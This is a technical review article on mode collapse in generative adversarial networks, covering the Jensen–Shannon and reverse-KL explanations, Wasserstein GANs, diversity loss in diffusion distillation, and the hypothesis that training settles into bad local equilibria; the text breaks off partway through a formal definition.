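# Mode Collapse in GANs as Convergence to Bad Local Equilibria

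## How a GAN is trained and what mode collapse is

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for making new data, usually images, that resemble a set of examples. It trains two neural networks against each other: a generator, which turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator, which scores samples as real or generated. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014).

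The best-known failure of GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator's samples have much less variety than the data. A mode is a cluster in the data, such as all the sevens in a collection of handwritten digits. A collapsed generator may draw excellent ones and sevens and hardly anything else. According to *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026), mode collapse remains the central concern with adversarial training. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but their explanations all start from how the two networks learn.

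### The game and its two generator losses

The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers, drawn from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and outputs a sample G(z). Many noise vectors give many samples, and p_gen denotes the distribution of those samples. The real examples come from a distribution p_data that nobody can write down. The discriminator D takes any sample x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks work on one quantity, the value function:

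V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is an average, over real examples in the first term and over noise vectors in the second. V is high when D scores real samples near 1 and generated ones near 0. Training changes the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's parameters to lower it. Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the generator learns about the training examples only through the discriminator, so if the discriminator's scores do not reflect a missing mode, nothing else in the loss will.

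The training algorithm alternates between updating D and updating G. To update D, it draws a small batch of real examples and a batch of noise vectors, then takes a gradient step, which changes D's parameters slightly in the direction that raises V fastest. After k such steps, it draws fresh noise and takes one step on G in the direction that lowers V. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which takes the least computation. Training D to completion every time would take too much computation, and D would overfit on a finite dataset. The alternating steps are meant to keep D close to its best setting as long as G changes slowly.

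Using the second term of V directly as the generator's loss gives the minimax loss, log(1 − D(G(z))). If D is written as σ(s), the logistic function of a raw score s, the slope of log(1 − σ(s)) with respect to s is −σ(s), or −D. Early in training the samples are poor and D is close to 0 on them, so the slope is also close to 0 and the generator gets the weakest correction on its worst samples. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested minimising the non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), instead. Its slope is −(1 − D), which is close to −1 when D is close to 0. However, the two players' losses then no longer sum to zero, and the classical theory covers only the minimax version.

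### What the generator minimises

Suppose G stays fixed and D can be any function at all. As an integral over x, the value function becomes

V = ∫ [ p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) ] dx

and D can take its best value separately at each x. With a = p_data(x) and b = p_gen(x), the expression a log y + b log(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

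D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Now let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_gen)/2. Then D* = p_data/2m and 1 − D* = p_gen/2m. Putting these back into V, each logarithm contributes a −log 2:

V(D*, G) = KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_gen ‖ m) − 2 log 2 = 2·JSD(p_data, p_gen) − 2 log 2

KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is half the sum of the two KL terms above. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it reaches its maximum, log 2, when they have no points in common. Against an optimal discriminator, the minimax generator minimises the JSD, so its only optimum is p_gen = p_data, which has all the variety of the data.

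If the discriminator is held fixed instead, only the second term of V depends on G, and G minimizes that term by sending every z to a point where D is highest. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) gave the proof, which earlier papers had left out. If a single point scores highest, the best generator produces only that point. Real training lies somewhere between these cases, since D is neither optimal nor fixed.

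### Equilibria, and what neural networks do to them

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies at which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A GAN is at a Nash equilibrium when p_gen = p_data and D = ½ everywhere, because the discriminator cannot tell identical distributions apart and the generator cannot improve its loss when every sample gets the same score.

Gradient steps only make small changes to the parameters, so Goodfellow's tutorial uses a weaker notion of equilibrium. A local equilibrium is a pair of networks at which neither player can gain by a *small* change of its own parameters. A formal version adds a tolerance ε so that tiny gains do not count. This definition does not guarantee that the generator is any good.

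The idealised game has no bad local equilibria. For a fixed D, V is an average over p_gen, so it is linear, and therefore convex, in p_gen. For a fixed p_gen, it is concave in D. Every local equilibrium of such a game is also a global one. Goodfellow and colleagues used the convexity in p_gen to show that p_gen converges to p_data, provided D reaches its optimum at each step and the updates to p_gen are small.

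The argument fails once the players are neural networks, because training then adjusts parameters rather than probabilities. Some of the resulting non-convexity matters a great deal, but some is harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged, so every good setting has many equally good copies, with worse settings in between. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that the theory updates the density directly, while practical training moves samples around.

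Suppose the data form two equal, widely separated clusters, and the generator reproduces the left one perfectly and ignores the right. The formula for D* gives the optimal discriminator a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 at the left cluster and 1 at the right. Moving one per cent of the generator's probability straight to the right cluster would immediately lower its loss. But a network's output changes continuously with its parameters, so a sample has to cross the gap, where p_data and D* are both 0. Its score therefore falls from 1/3 to 0 before it can rise. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, described the practical objective as typically very far from convex in the generator's parameters and very far from concave in the discriminator's.

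### Three failures under one name

The 2014 paper already warned of a "Helvetica scenario", in which G maps too many noise vectors to the same output. In complete collapse, every noise vector produces the same image. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may keep producing views of the same dog.

In mode dropping, by contrast, whole clusters of the data never appear in the generator's output. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, give the example of a model trained on animal pictures that include lizards but which never generates a lizard. They stress that mode dropping and many-to-one mapping can each occur without the other, although the literature seldom separates them. For example, a generator could produce a different picture for every noise vector and still never produce a lizard.

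The remaining failure is low variety within a mode that the generator covers. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) illustrates this with a generator that produces all ten digits, but each in only a few styles of handwriting. Lin, Huang and Liu argue in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) that this failure can persist even when training is stable, and they propose an extra loss term to reduce it.

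Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Huang and colleagues treat "mode collapse" and "mode dropping" as interchangeable while conceding that they are technically distinct. In *CADMA* (2026), a paper on evaluation, "mode collapse" means only that a generator over-produces certain samples. The least confusing convention is to use "mode collapse" for any large shortfall in variety and "mode dropping" for missing clusters. The distinction matters when explaining these failures, because a cause of one need not cause the others.

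### Counting modes

The clearest tests of mode collapse use synthetic data with known modes. A standard example is a ring of eight small Gaussian clusters in the plane. In the version Lin, Khetan and colleagues used, the centres lie on a circle of radius 1 and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.01, so neighbouring centres are more than 75 standard deviations apart. A mode counts as lost if none of 2,500 generated points falls within three standard deviations of its centre. Over ten runs, an ordinary GAN covered 6.3 of the eight modes on average. Yet 98.2% of its points lay close to a centre, compared with 98.9% for the real distribution, so its individual samples were almost as good as real data even though modes were missing.

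Stacked MNIST extends the idea to images. Each image combines three random digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, as its red, green and blue channels, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 modes of roughly equal size. A separately trained classifier identifies the digit in each channel of a generated image, and a mode counts as covered if at least one sample lands in it. The coverage fraction r is the number of covered modes divided by 1,000. With the usual 26,000 or so samples, a faithful generator would put about 26 in each mode and almost never miss one, so gaps are not sampling noise. The rule can overstate coverage, because one sample is enough to cover a mode, even if the classifier mislabeled it.

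For that reason experimenters also report the reverse KL divergence between the generator's distribution over the 1,000 labels and a uniform one. *VEEGAN* (2017) reports 99 modes and a divergence of 3.40 for DCGAN, a standard convolutional design. A generator spread evenly over 99 modes would score log(1000/99), about 2.3, so DCGAN also covered those modes unevenly.

The number of modes a GAN covers depends heavily on the sizes of its networks, so a mode count means little unless those sizes are given. Metz and colleagues found that an ordinary GAN covered about 31 modes when its discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size and 628 when it was half. They also found that larger models covered all 1,000 modes without any special remedy for mode collapse.

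The modes in photographs of faces can't be counted, so Lin, Khetan and colleagues looked for duplicates. From each batch of 1,024 generated faces, they picked the 20 closest pairs by pixel distance and asked three people whether any pair was a duplicate. For DCGAN, the share of batches with a duplicate ranged from 42% to 100%, depending on the size of the discriminator. If a generator produced all its images with equal probability, duplicates in half of such batches would imply that it could produce only about 750,000 distinct images.

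### Why the common image scores are indirect

Most papers on natural images report other metrics, such as the Inception Score. This score uses Inception, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The score rises when the classifier is confident about each generated image and when the predicted classes are varied overall. It can therefore detect missing classes, but not a lack of variety within a class. As *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) notes, a generator with one good image per class would maximise it.

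The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares real and generated images through the features Inception computes for them. It summarises each set by a mean μ and a covariance Σ and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where r marks real and g generated images, and lower is better. Unlike the Inception Score it can detect reduced variety within a class, but it mixes quality and variety in one number. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), two models score 32 and 29 on MNIST, and another two score 65 and 62 on celebrity faces, while their samples look very different. The mixture also shifts with the data. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID follows image quality more closely on face collections and variety more closely on ImageNet.

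Precision and recall are meant to separate the two. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines precision as the share of generated images that fall inside the estimated support of the real data (the region where real images occur), and recall as the share of real images that fall inside the estimated support of the generated ones. A fall in recall is a reasonable sign of mode dropping but a poor sign of low variety within modes, since a few stray samples can stretch the estimated support. Lin, Huang and Liu trained a GAN with a gradient penalty on points spread around a circle and measured a recall of 0.948. Coverage, a stricter measure of the share of real points that have generated samples close by, was only 0.372 because the samples had bunched on narrow arcs. None of these scores is nearly as direct as a mode count, and the full title of *Position*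 (2025) calls all current metrics of this kind flawed.

### Stuck or misdirected?

Even an exact mode count does not explain how the generator lost its modes. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) distinguishes a "divergence" viewpoint on collapse from an "algorithmic" one, and the two lead to different diagnoses. The divergence view relies on the JSD identity. When the discriminator is close to optimal, the generator is descending a divergence. Where real and generated data do not overlap, that divergence stays at log 2 however the samples move, so it gives the generator no useful signal. The algorithmic view looks at the game and the steps the two networks take in it. In 2017 Kodali, Abernethy, Hays and Kira proposed that those steps lead the networks into a bad local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either of them.

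## The explanation from disjoint supports and low-dimensional manifolds

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave the divergence view its standard form. They observed that the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator improved, regardless of the generator loss, even though a better discriminator should help the generator by bringing the minimax loss closer to the JSD. They attributed this to real and generated images filling so little of the space of possible images that a discriminator can almost always separate them perfectly.

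### Thin sets in a large space

A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image sets 12,288 numbers using only 100 inputs. Its possible outputs are like an infinitely thin sheet of paper in a room, which may bend and fold but takes up no volume. Such a sheet is called a low-dimensional manifold and has measure zero, meaning that a point picked at random in the room has probability zero of landing on it. The distribution p_gen therefore has no density on the space of images.

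Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the usual generator networks cannot fill a space with more dimensions than their noise. Continuity alone does not rule this out, because some continuous curves fill a whole square. A network made of linear layers and rectifiers (units that multiply negative inputs by one constant and positive inputs by another) is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the noise space. Each piece of the output is therefore flat and has at most as many dimensions as the noise. If the noise has fewer dimensions than the data space, these pieces together have measure zero. The proof for smooth units such as the sigmoid is longer.

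The explanation also depends on the empirical premise that real images, too, lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Arjovsky and Bottou relied on earlier evidence for this premise. It is plausible, since almost any random array of pixels looks like static.

### Perfect discriminators

If the two supports are closed, bounded and disjoint, some smallest distance δ > 0 separates them. Thickening each support by δ/3 keeps them disjoint, so a smooth function can equal 1 on the thickened real set and 0 on the thickened generated set. As a discriminator, this function makes no mistakes, and because it is constant around every sample, its gradient with respect to the sample is zero, as Theorem 2.1 states.

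Theorem 2.2 covers supports that cross. Two curves in a plane usually cross at isolated points, and if they share a whole stretch, an arbitrarily small random shift removes that overlap. Likewise, after such a shift, two manifolds of less than full dimension either don't meet or meet in a set of lower dimension than either. If each distribution spreads its probability smoothly over its own manifold, the meeting points have probability zero under both. A perfect discriminator therefore still exists, and its gradient is zero at almost every sample.

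Under these conditions the JSD equals log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite (Theorem 2.3), however close the manifolds are. A generator whose images are very close to real ones therefore gets the same values as one that outputs static.

A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one, so Arjovsky and Bottou bounded the generator's gradient for an approximation. Let ε limit the error in D, counting both its values and its slopes, and let M limit how strongly the samples respond to the generator's parameters. Under the minimax loss the gradient is an average of −(slope of D) × (response of the sample) / (1 − D). At generated samples the perfect discriminator and its slope are both 0. The numerator is therefore smaller than εM and the denominator larger than 1 − ε, which gives Theorem 2.4:

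‖∇_θ E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]‖ < M · ε / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01, the gradient is at most about one per cent of M. Training with the minimax loss is therefore difficult, because the updates are inaccurate when the discriminator is poor and close to zero when it is good.

### Experiments with a frozen generator

To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data). At each stage they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero every time, even after 25 epochs, when the generator's samples were remarkably good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 iterations. A discriminator with no error implies that the JSD is at its maximum. The discriminator could in principle reach zero error by memorising the real images, but 50 iterations is little time to do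 so.

They then measured the gradient that the frozen generator would have received. With the minimax loss, the gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations. With the non-saturating loss, it grew and fluctuated more and more, except when the DCGAN had already converged. Updates along these gradients made the samples noticeably worse.

The experiment is good evidence about gradients near the optimal discriminator but weaker evidence about mode collapse, because it did not measure the number of modes and it trained the discriminator for 4,000 steps against a fixed generator, far more than the usual one or few steps per generator update.

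Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, plotted a lower bound on the JSD during ordinary GAN training and found that it often stayed very close to log 2, the JSD's maximum. In some of these runs the samples were meaningful and improving, while in others the generator had collapsed to a single nonsensical image. A JSD near its maximum therefore cannot on its own explain why one run collapses and another does not.

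### From missing gradients to missing modes

A generator that receives no gradient stops learning, but this does not obviously make it lose a mode. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li et al., 2016) linked the two problems.

When the two distributions overlap, the discriminator gives higher scores to real data in modes that are short of generated samples. In the earlier example of two clusters, the cluster that the generator covered scored 1/3 and the missing one scored 1. If the generated samples lie beside the real data instead of among them, this difference disappears, because the discriminator scores all real data near 1, including data in modes that the generator already covers. The generator is then not penalized for missing a mode, and Che and colleagues saw no reason why it should not collapse onto a few major modes.

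They added that the generator only gets gradients at points where it already produces samples. In their illustration, the gradient pushes most samples towards a major mode, and only samples very close to a minor mode move towards that one. The generator may produce hardly any such samples. To fix this, they trained an encoder that turns each real image into a noise vector, and trained the generator so that the discriminator scores the image rebuilt from that vector as real. Every mode in the data then contributes to the generator's loss.

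This is the most direct explanation of how disjoint supports lead to lost modes, but it relies on reasoning about what the discriminator's scores should be. It predicts equal scores across modes, which an experimenter could check.

### The reverse-KL argument

Arjovsky and Bottou explained mode dropping differently, without disjoint supports. They asked which divergence the non-saturating loss follows when the discriminator is optimal.

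Fix the generator's parameters at θ₀ and let D* be the optimal discriminator for them. Any discriminator satisfies

−log D = log((1 − D)/D) − log(1 − D)

For D*, the ratio (1 − D*)/D* is p_gen/p_data. The average of the first term over generated samples is therefore the reverse KL, KL(p_gen ‖ p_data). Strictly, θ also appears inside the logarithm of the reverse KL, but that part of the gradient averages to zero at θ₀. The second term is the minimax loss with its sign reversed, and the gradient of the minimax loss is that of 2·JSD. Together they give Theorem 2.5:

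∇_θ E_z[−log D*(G(z))] = ∇_θ [KL(p_gen ‖ p_data) − 2·JSD(p_gen, p_data)] at θ = θ₀

The reverse KL is an average of log(p_gen/p_data) over generated samples. It is infinite if the generator produces samples where the data have zero probability. A mode with no generated samples adds nothing to the average, so dropping it raises the reverse KL only because the missing probability moves to other modes and increases p_gen/p_data there. If the data have many equally likely, well-separated modes and the generator reproduces a fraction r of them perfectly, this ratio is 1/r at every generated sample. The reverse KL is then log(1/r), which is only 0.69 when half the modes are missing, whereas KL(p_data ‖ p_gen), the divergence behind maximum-likelihood training, is infinite. The JSD treats implausible samples and missing modes alike, so Arjovsky and Bottou did not expect it to offset the reverse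 KL's asymmetry. In their view, this asymmetry explains why stabilised GANs make good-looking samples but drop many modes.

The minus sign in front of the JSD worried them, because it seems to push the distributions apart. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that the worry was unnecessary. The whole expression equals 2·KL(m ‖ p_data), where m is the average of p_data and p_gen. It is an ordinary divergence, zero only when the distributions match, and they named it the softened reverse KL. For a generator that covers a fraction r of the modes it comes to

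(1 + r) · log((1 + r)/r) − 2 log 2

or about 0.26 when half are missing.

Shannon and colleagues checked the identity by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two. The generator settled near the minimum of the JSD with the minimax loss, and near the minimum of the softened reverse KL with the non-saturating loss. They also compared divergences by how fast the penalty grows as a mismatch becomes extreme. The softened reverse KL heavily penalizes generated samples in implausible places, but it penalizes large shortfalls in coverage even less than the plain reverse KL does.

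But dropping a mode still adds to the loss, even if only slightly. The softened reverse KL falls steadily as r rises to 1, so a generator that could cover every mode would lower its loss by doing so. The explanation therefore also requires something that prevents the generator from covering every mode, such as too little capacity or a path that gradient descent cannot follow. Shannon and colleagues also examined StyleGAN, a successful face generator trained with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty. Its discriminator could easily tell real faces from generated ones most of the time, yet they saw no substantial sign of dropped modes. So neither easy separation nor this loss guarantees mode dropping.

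### Two arguments with different premises

The perfect-discriminator argument and the reverse-KL argument cannot both apply at the same point in training, because the first assumes that real and generated data have practically no overlap, while the second assumes that both distributions have densities and that these overlap. Without overlap, the reverse KL is infinite before and after a small step, so it has no gradient to follow.

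When the supports are disjoint, the non-saturating loss behaves differently (Theorem 2.6). Its gradient contains the slope of D divided by D, and for a perfect discriminator both are zero at generated samples. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the errors in D and in its slope as independent Gaussian noise. The ratio of two such errors follows a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that it has no defined mean or finite variance. If the size of the updates is capped, they average to zero and carry no information.

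Arjovsky and Bottou conceded that independent errors are too strong an assumption. The noise model also lets D fall below zero, which a real discriminator's output cannot do. The growing, noisy gradients in their frozen-generator experiment are better evidence for instability than the theorem.

If the supports of the data and generator distributions do not overlap, updates should vanish under the minimax loss or become erratic under the non-saturating loss. If they do overlap, the non-saturating loss should give usable gradients, and the generator should make plausible samples from too few modes. A run that stays stable and gradually loses modes fits the reverse-KL argument much better, whereas one that stalls or diverges suggests a perfect discriminator.

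Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, nevertheless attributed to Arjovsky and Bottou a single "prevalent view" of both mode collapse and instability. They summarized it as the claim that disjoint or low-dimensional supports maximize the KL and JS divergences, leaving the generator with no useful gradient. They omitted the reverse-KL argument, which was Arjovsky and Bottou's actual explanation of mode dropping. Their main objection still applies to both arguments, because both assume a near-optimal discriminator, whereas practical training takes only a few discriminator steps at a time.

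### Parallel lines and the Wasserstein distance

If the problem is that the divergences ignore distance, one remedy is to blur the data. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both real and generated samples before the discriminator scores them. The noisy distributions have overlapping densities, so even an optimal discriminator gives smooth gradients, and the experimenter can reduce the noise during training. The other remedy is to use a different measure of distance.

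The best-known illustration comes from Arjovsky and colleagues. The real data are the points (0, Z), where Z is uniform between 0 and 1, so they form a vertical line segment in the plane. The generator has one parameter θ and outputs (θ, Z), a parallel segment at horizontal distance |θ|. The best generator has θ = 0.

When θ ≠ 0, the segments do not touch. The optimal discriminator scores one segment 1 and the other 0, the JSD is log 2, and both KL divergences are infinite. All three divergences drop to zero at θ = 0. Because the JSD is constant everywhere else, a generator at θ = 0.001 gets no more guidance from it than one at θ = 1.

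The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, does change with θ. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance:

W(p_data, p_gen) = min over γ of E_(x,y)~γ [‖x − y‖]

Here γ is a transport plan, a joint distribution that pairs each real point x with a generated point y, and the minimum is over all plans whose marginals are p_data and p_gen. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019), a tutorial, gives an example with ten shovelfuls of earth in four neighbouring piles. Piles of 3, 2, 1 and 4 become piles of 1, 2, 4 and 3 when two shovelfuls move from the first pile to the second, two from the second to the third, and one from the fourth to the third. The distance is 5 because these moves carry five shovelfuls one pile each.

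For the parallel lines, every point must move |θ| sideways, so W = |θ|. W decreases smoothly as the lines approach each other, and its slope always indicates the direction towards the solution.

The example does not include mode collapse. The generator covers the full length of its segment for every θ, so its samples can be in the wrong place but never lack variety. What happens when someone trains a GAN on this problem is a separate question. Now suppose the data form two equal clusters a distance L apart and the generator covers only one. Half of its probability must move a distance L, so W = L/2. The reverse KL is log 2 for any L, provided the clusters stay separate. The Wasserstein distance therefore penalizes a missing mode more the farther away it is.

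### What the Wasserstein GAN was supposed to cure

Searching over all transport plans is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues used an equivalent formula, in which W is the largest value of E_data[f(x)] − E_z[f(G(z))] over all functions f whose slope never exceeds 1. A network called the critic replaces the discriminator and learns f. It outputs a raw score instead of a probability, so its output does not flatten out when it becomes confident. To limit the slope, they clipped every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update, a method they called "clearly terrible". Gradient penalties later replaced clipping.

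Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proved that the Wasserstein distance W changes continuously with the parameters of an ordinary feedforward generator and is differentiable almost everywhere, and that neither property holds in general for the Jensen-Shannon or KL divergences. One can therefore train the critic as far as possible without making the generator's gradient vanish.

The paper's boldest claim is that training the critic to optimality "makes it impossible to collapse modes". According to the paper, collapse happens because the generator moves all its samples to the points that a fixed discriminator scores highest. An optimal critic would respond to each move by lowering the score of a crowded region. This explanation has little to do with disjoint supports and belongs more to the algorithmic view than to the divergence view. In principle, it also applies to an optimal discriminator in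 a standard GAN. The Wasserstein distance matters because it makes training the critic to optimality feasible. Even then, gradient descent on W could get stuck, since W need not be convex in a network's weights.

The experiments compared a standard GAN with a Wasserstein GAN on 64 × 64 pixel photographs of bedrooms, using three generators: a DCGAN, a stripped-down DCGAN without batch normalisation (a standard way to stabilise training), and a plain network with four hidden layers. Both methods worked with the DCGAN. The standard GAN failed to learn with the stripped-down DCGAN and showed a lot of mode collapse with the plain network. The Wasserstein GAN produced reasonable samples with all three generators, and Arjovsky and colleagues reported no evidence of mode collapse in any experiment.

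That is a gain in robustness but weak evidence about modes, because the bedroom images have no labelled modes to count and the finding rests on looking at samples. The critic took five steps per generator update, which is more than usual but does not make it optimal. Training also became unstable at times with high learning rates or with Adam, a widely used momentum-based optimiser.

### The reverse-KL argument in diffusion distillation

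The reverse-KL argument now matters most outside GANs. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, which is slow, so researchers distil it by training a fast "student" generator to match the slow "teacher" in one step or a few. In a popular method, distribution matching distillation (DMD), the student minimises the reverse KL from its own distribution to the teacher's. The gradient at a sample is the slope of log p_student minus the slope of log p_teacher. An auxiliary network trained on the student's output estimates the first slope, and the teacher provides the second.

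Distribution matching distillation (DMD) offers a partial test of the two arguments. It adds noise to the samples before comparing the distributions, much as Arjovsky and Bottou had suggested for GANs. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the noise brings student and teacher onto overlapping support. The students still lose variety, so disjoint supports are a poor explanation. The paper points to the reverse KL together with a student whose capacity is too limited to hold all the teacher's variety.

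*Data-Forcing Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reverse KL averages over the student's own samples, so a region where the student no longer produces samples contributes no penalty and no gradient. Half of the time, the method computes the teacher's slope on a real video instead of the student's output. In video generators, a few hundred more training steps with this change restored much of the lost variety. The change worked only on a student that was already well trained, and training from scratch with it failed to converge.

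*CoDMD* (2026) gives an exact version for separated modes. If a student can represent only one mode, and that mode holds a share π of the teacher's probability, the reverse KL is −log π, so the best choice is the largest mode. The restriction to one mode comes from the student, and the divergence only determines which mode it keeps.

Changing the divergence should then help, and it does, modestly. In *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025) trained one-step students on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (at 64 × 64 pixels), changed only the divergence, and measured variety by recall.

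| Divergence | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 recall | ImageNet FID | ImageNet recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.13 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| Softened reverse KL | 2.21 | 0.60 | not reported | not reported |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.00 | 0.62 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| Forward KL, KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) | 1.92 | 0.62 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| Multi-step teacher | 1.79 | 0.63 | 2.35 | 0.68 |

On CIFAR-10, the divergences that penalize missing modes most closed two thirds of the recall gap between student and teacher. On ImageNet, the choice of divergence barely affected recall. All the students started from the teacher's weights and trained against a discriminator, which may have narrowed the gaps in recall. Adding a discriminator is a common remedy for mode dropping in distillation, even though GANs are prone to it.

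The softened reverse KL did no better than the plain one, as the analysis by Shannon and colleagues would suggest. *FVGen* (2025), a method for generating new camera views of a scene, nonetheless uses a divergence with the same name to reduce mode dropping.

Other papers describe both mode collapse and gradient problems when student and teacher start far apart. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) reports students that collapse to a subset of modes, gradients that explode where the teacher's density is near zero, and a JSD stuck at log 2. To avoid this, it pre-trains the student until the distributions overlap. *VDOT++* (2026) warns that the reverse KL can either neglect modes or give unstable gradients when the distributions are separated.

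A competing explanation is that the loss of variety comes from the first denoising step, which fixes the layout of the image. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested this by running the original model for the first step or steps and the distilled model for the rest, which restored variety without retraining. Wu and colleagues also preserved variety by training the student's first step to imitate the teacher and keeping the DMD gradient away from it. Their result fits either explanation, because the reverse KL no longer acts on the first step. But *STRIDE* (2026) notes that adversarial and consistency distillation also reduce variety, and consistency distillation imitates the teacher's denoising path without using a reverse KL.

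The gradient formula shows why the choice of divergence can matter so little. If a student reproduces one isolated mode exactly, p_student and p_teacher differ only by a constant factor inside that mode, so their logarithms have the same slope and the DMD gradient is zero, even though the reverse KL is not. Xu and colleagues proved that for a family of divergences, including the JSD, the gradient is this same difference in slopes multiplied by a weight, so none of them moves the student towards the missing modes. Noise helps only where it is strong enough to blur the modes together. The GAN with two clusters has the same problem, since its optimal discriminator is flat across the covered cluster.

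## The hypothesis that training settles into a bad local equilibrium

The divergence arguments concern what the generator minimises when the discriminator is near-optimal. Kodali and colleagues dropped that assumption and treated GAN training as a repeated game in which each network takes small steps against an opponent that keeps changing. They proved that this process leads to the right solution when the game is convex-concave. The proof does not hold for deep networks, and their explanation of mode collapse is a hypothesis about what happens in that case.

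### No-regret play in a convex–concave game

Let φ be the generator's parameters, θ the discriminator's, and J(φ, θ) the value function V written in terms of them. The generator is trained to lower J and the discriminator to raise it. Suppose J is convex in φ and concave in θ, and φ and θ each range over a closed, bounded, convex set. Sion's minimax theorem then gives the game a single value V*, which is both the lowest J the generator can guarantee and the highest J the discriminator can guarantee. There may be several equilibria, but they all have this payoff.

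Finding an equilibrium takes some care. If each player always jumps to its best reply to the other's last move, play can go round for ever, as it does in rock, paper, scissors. No-regret methods avoid this. In round t the generator treats J(φ, θ_t) as its loss, and its regret after T rounds is

R₁(T) = Σ_t J(φ_t, θ_t) − min_φ Σ_t J(φ, θ_t)

The generator's regret R₁(T) is its total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single setting, chosen with hindsight. The discriminator's regret R₂(T) has the signs reversed. A method has no regret if R(T)/T shrinks to zero. Online gradient descent, which takes one gradient step on each round's loss, has this property when the losses are convex and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. This method closely resembles how people train GANs.

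The guarantee concerns the average parameters over all rounds, φ̄ and θ̄:

max_θ J(φ̄, θ) ≤ max_θ (1/T) Σ_t J(φ_t, θ), because J is convex in φ

= (1/T) Σ_t J(φ_t, θ_t) + R₂/T, by the definition of R₂

= min_φ (1/T) Σ_t J(φ, θ_t) + (R₁ + R₂)/T, by the definition of R₁

≤ min_φ J(φ, θ̄) + (R₁ + R₂)/T, because J is concave in θ

V* lies between the last line's minimum and the first line's maximum, so both values are within (R₁ + R₂)/T of V*. The averaged pair therefore approaches an equilibrium as both players' regret per round goes to zero. The argument also holds when each round uses a random real example and a random noise vector. However, its guarantee for unseen data requires a fresh real example each round, and GAN training reuses a finite dataset.

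Kodali and colleagues validly concluded that the adversarial set-up is not wholly responsible for the trouble with GANs. They also wrote that alternating gradient updates will be stable in the convex–concave case, but this does not follow, because the guarantee covers only the players' average positions and the players themselves may never settle. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which one player minimises xy by changing x and the other minimises −xy by changing y. The game is convex–concave and has its equilibrium at x = y = 0, yet gradient descent orbits that point without ever stopping there. The average position over a full orbit is the equilibrium.

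### Local equilibria and the hypothesis

With deep networks J is no longer convex–concave, and the argument fails in two places. First, regret is measured against the best setting in hindsight, which is now the global minimum of a non-convex function and NP-hard to find in general. Second, two generators that differ only in the order of their hidden units produce the same images, but a network with the average of their weights will usually produce something else, and probably something worse.

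*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that players in a finite zero-sum game need not worry about which equilibrium they reach, because all have the same payoff. In a non-convex game, however, small steps can only be expected to find locally good points, and some of these may be much better than others. Kodali and colleagues call the GAN game "ill-posed" for this reason.

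Their formal definition puts numbers on the "small change" in a local equilibrium. A pair (φ*, θ*) is an ε-approximate local equilibrium if, for some radius η,

J(φ*, θ*) ≤ J(φ′, θ*) + ε for every φ′ within η of φ*

J(φ*, θ*) ≥ J(φ*, θ′) − ε for every θ′ within η of θ*

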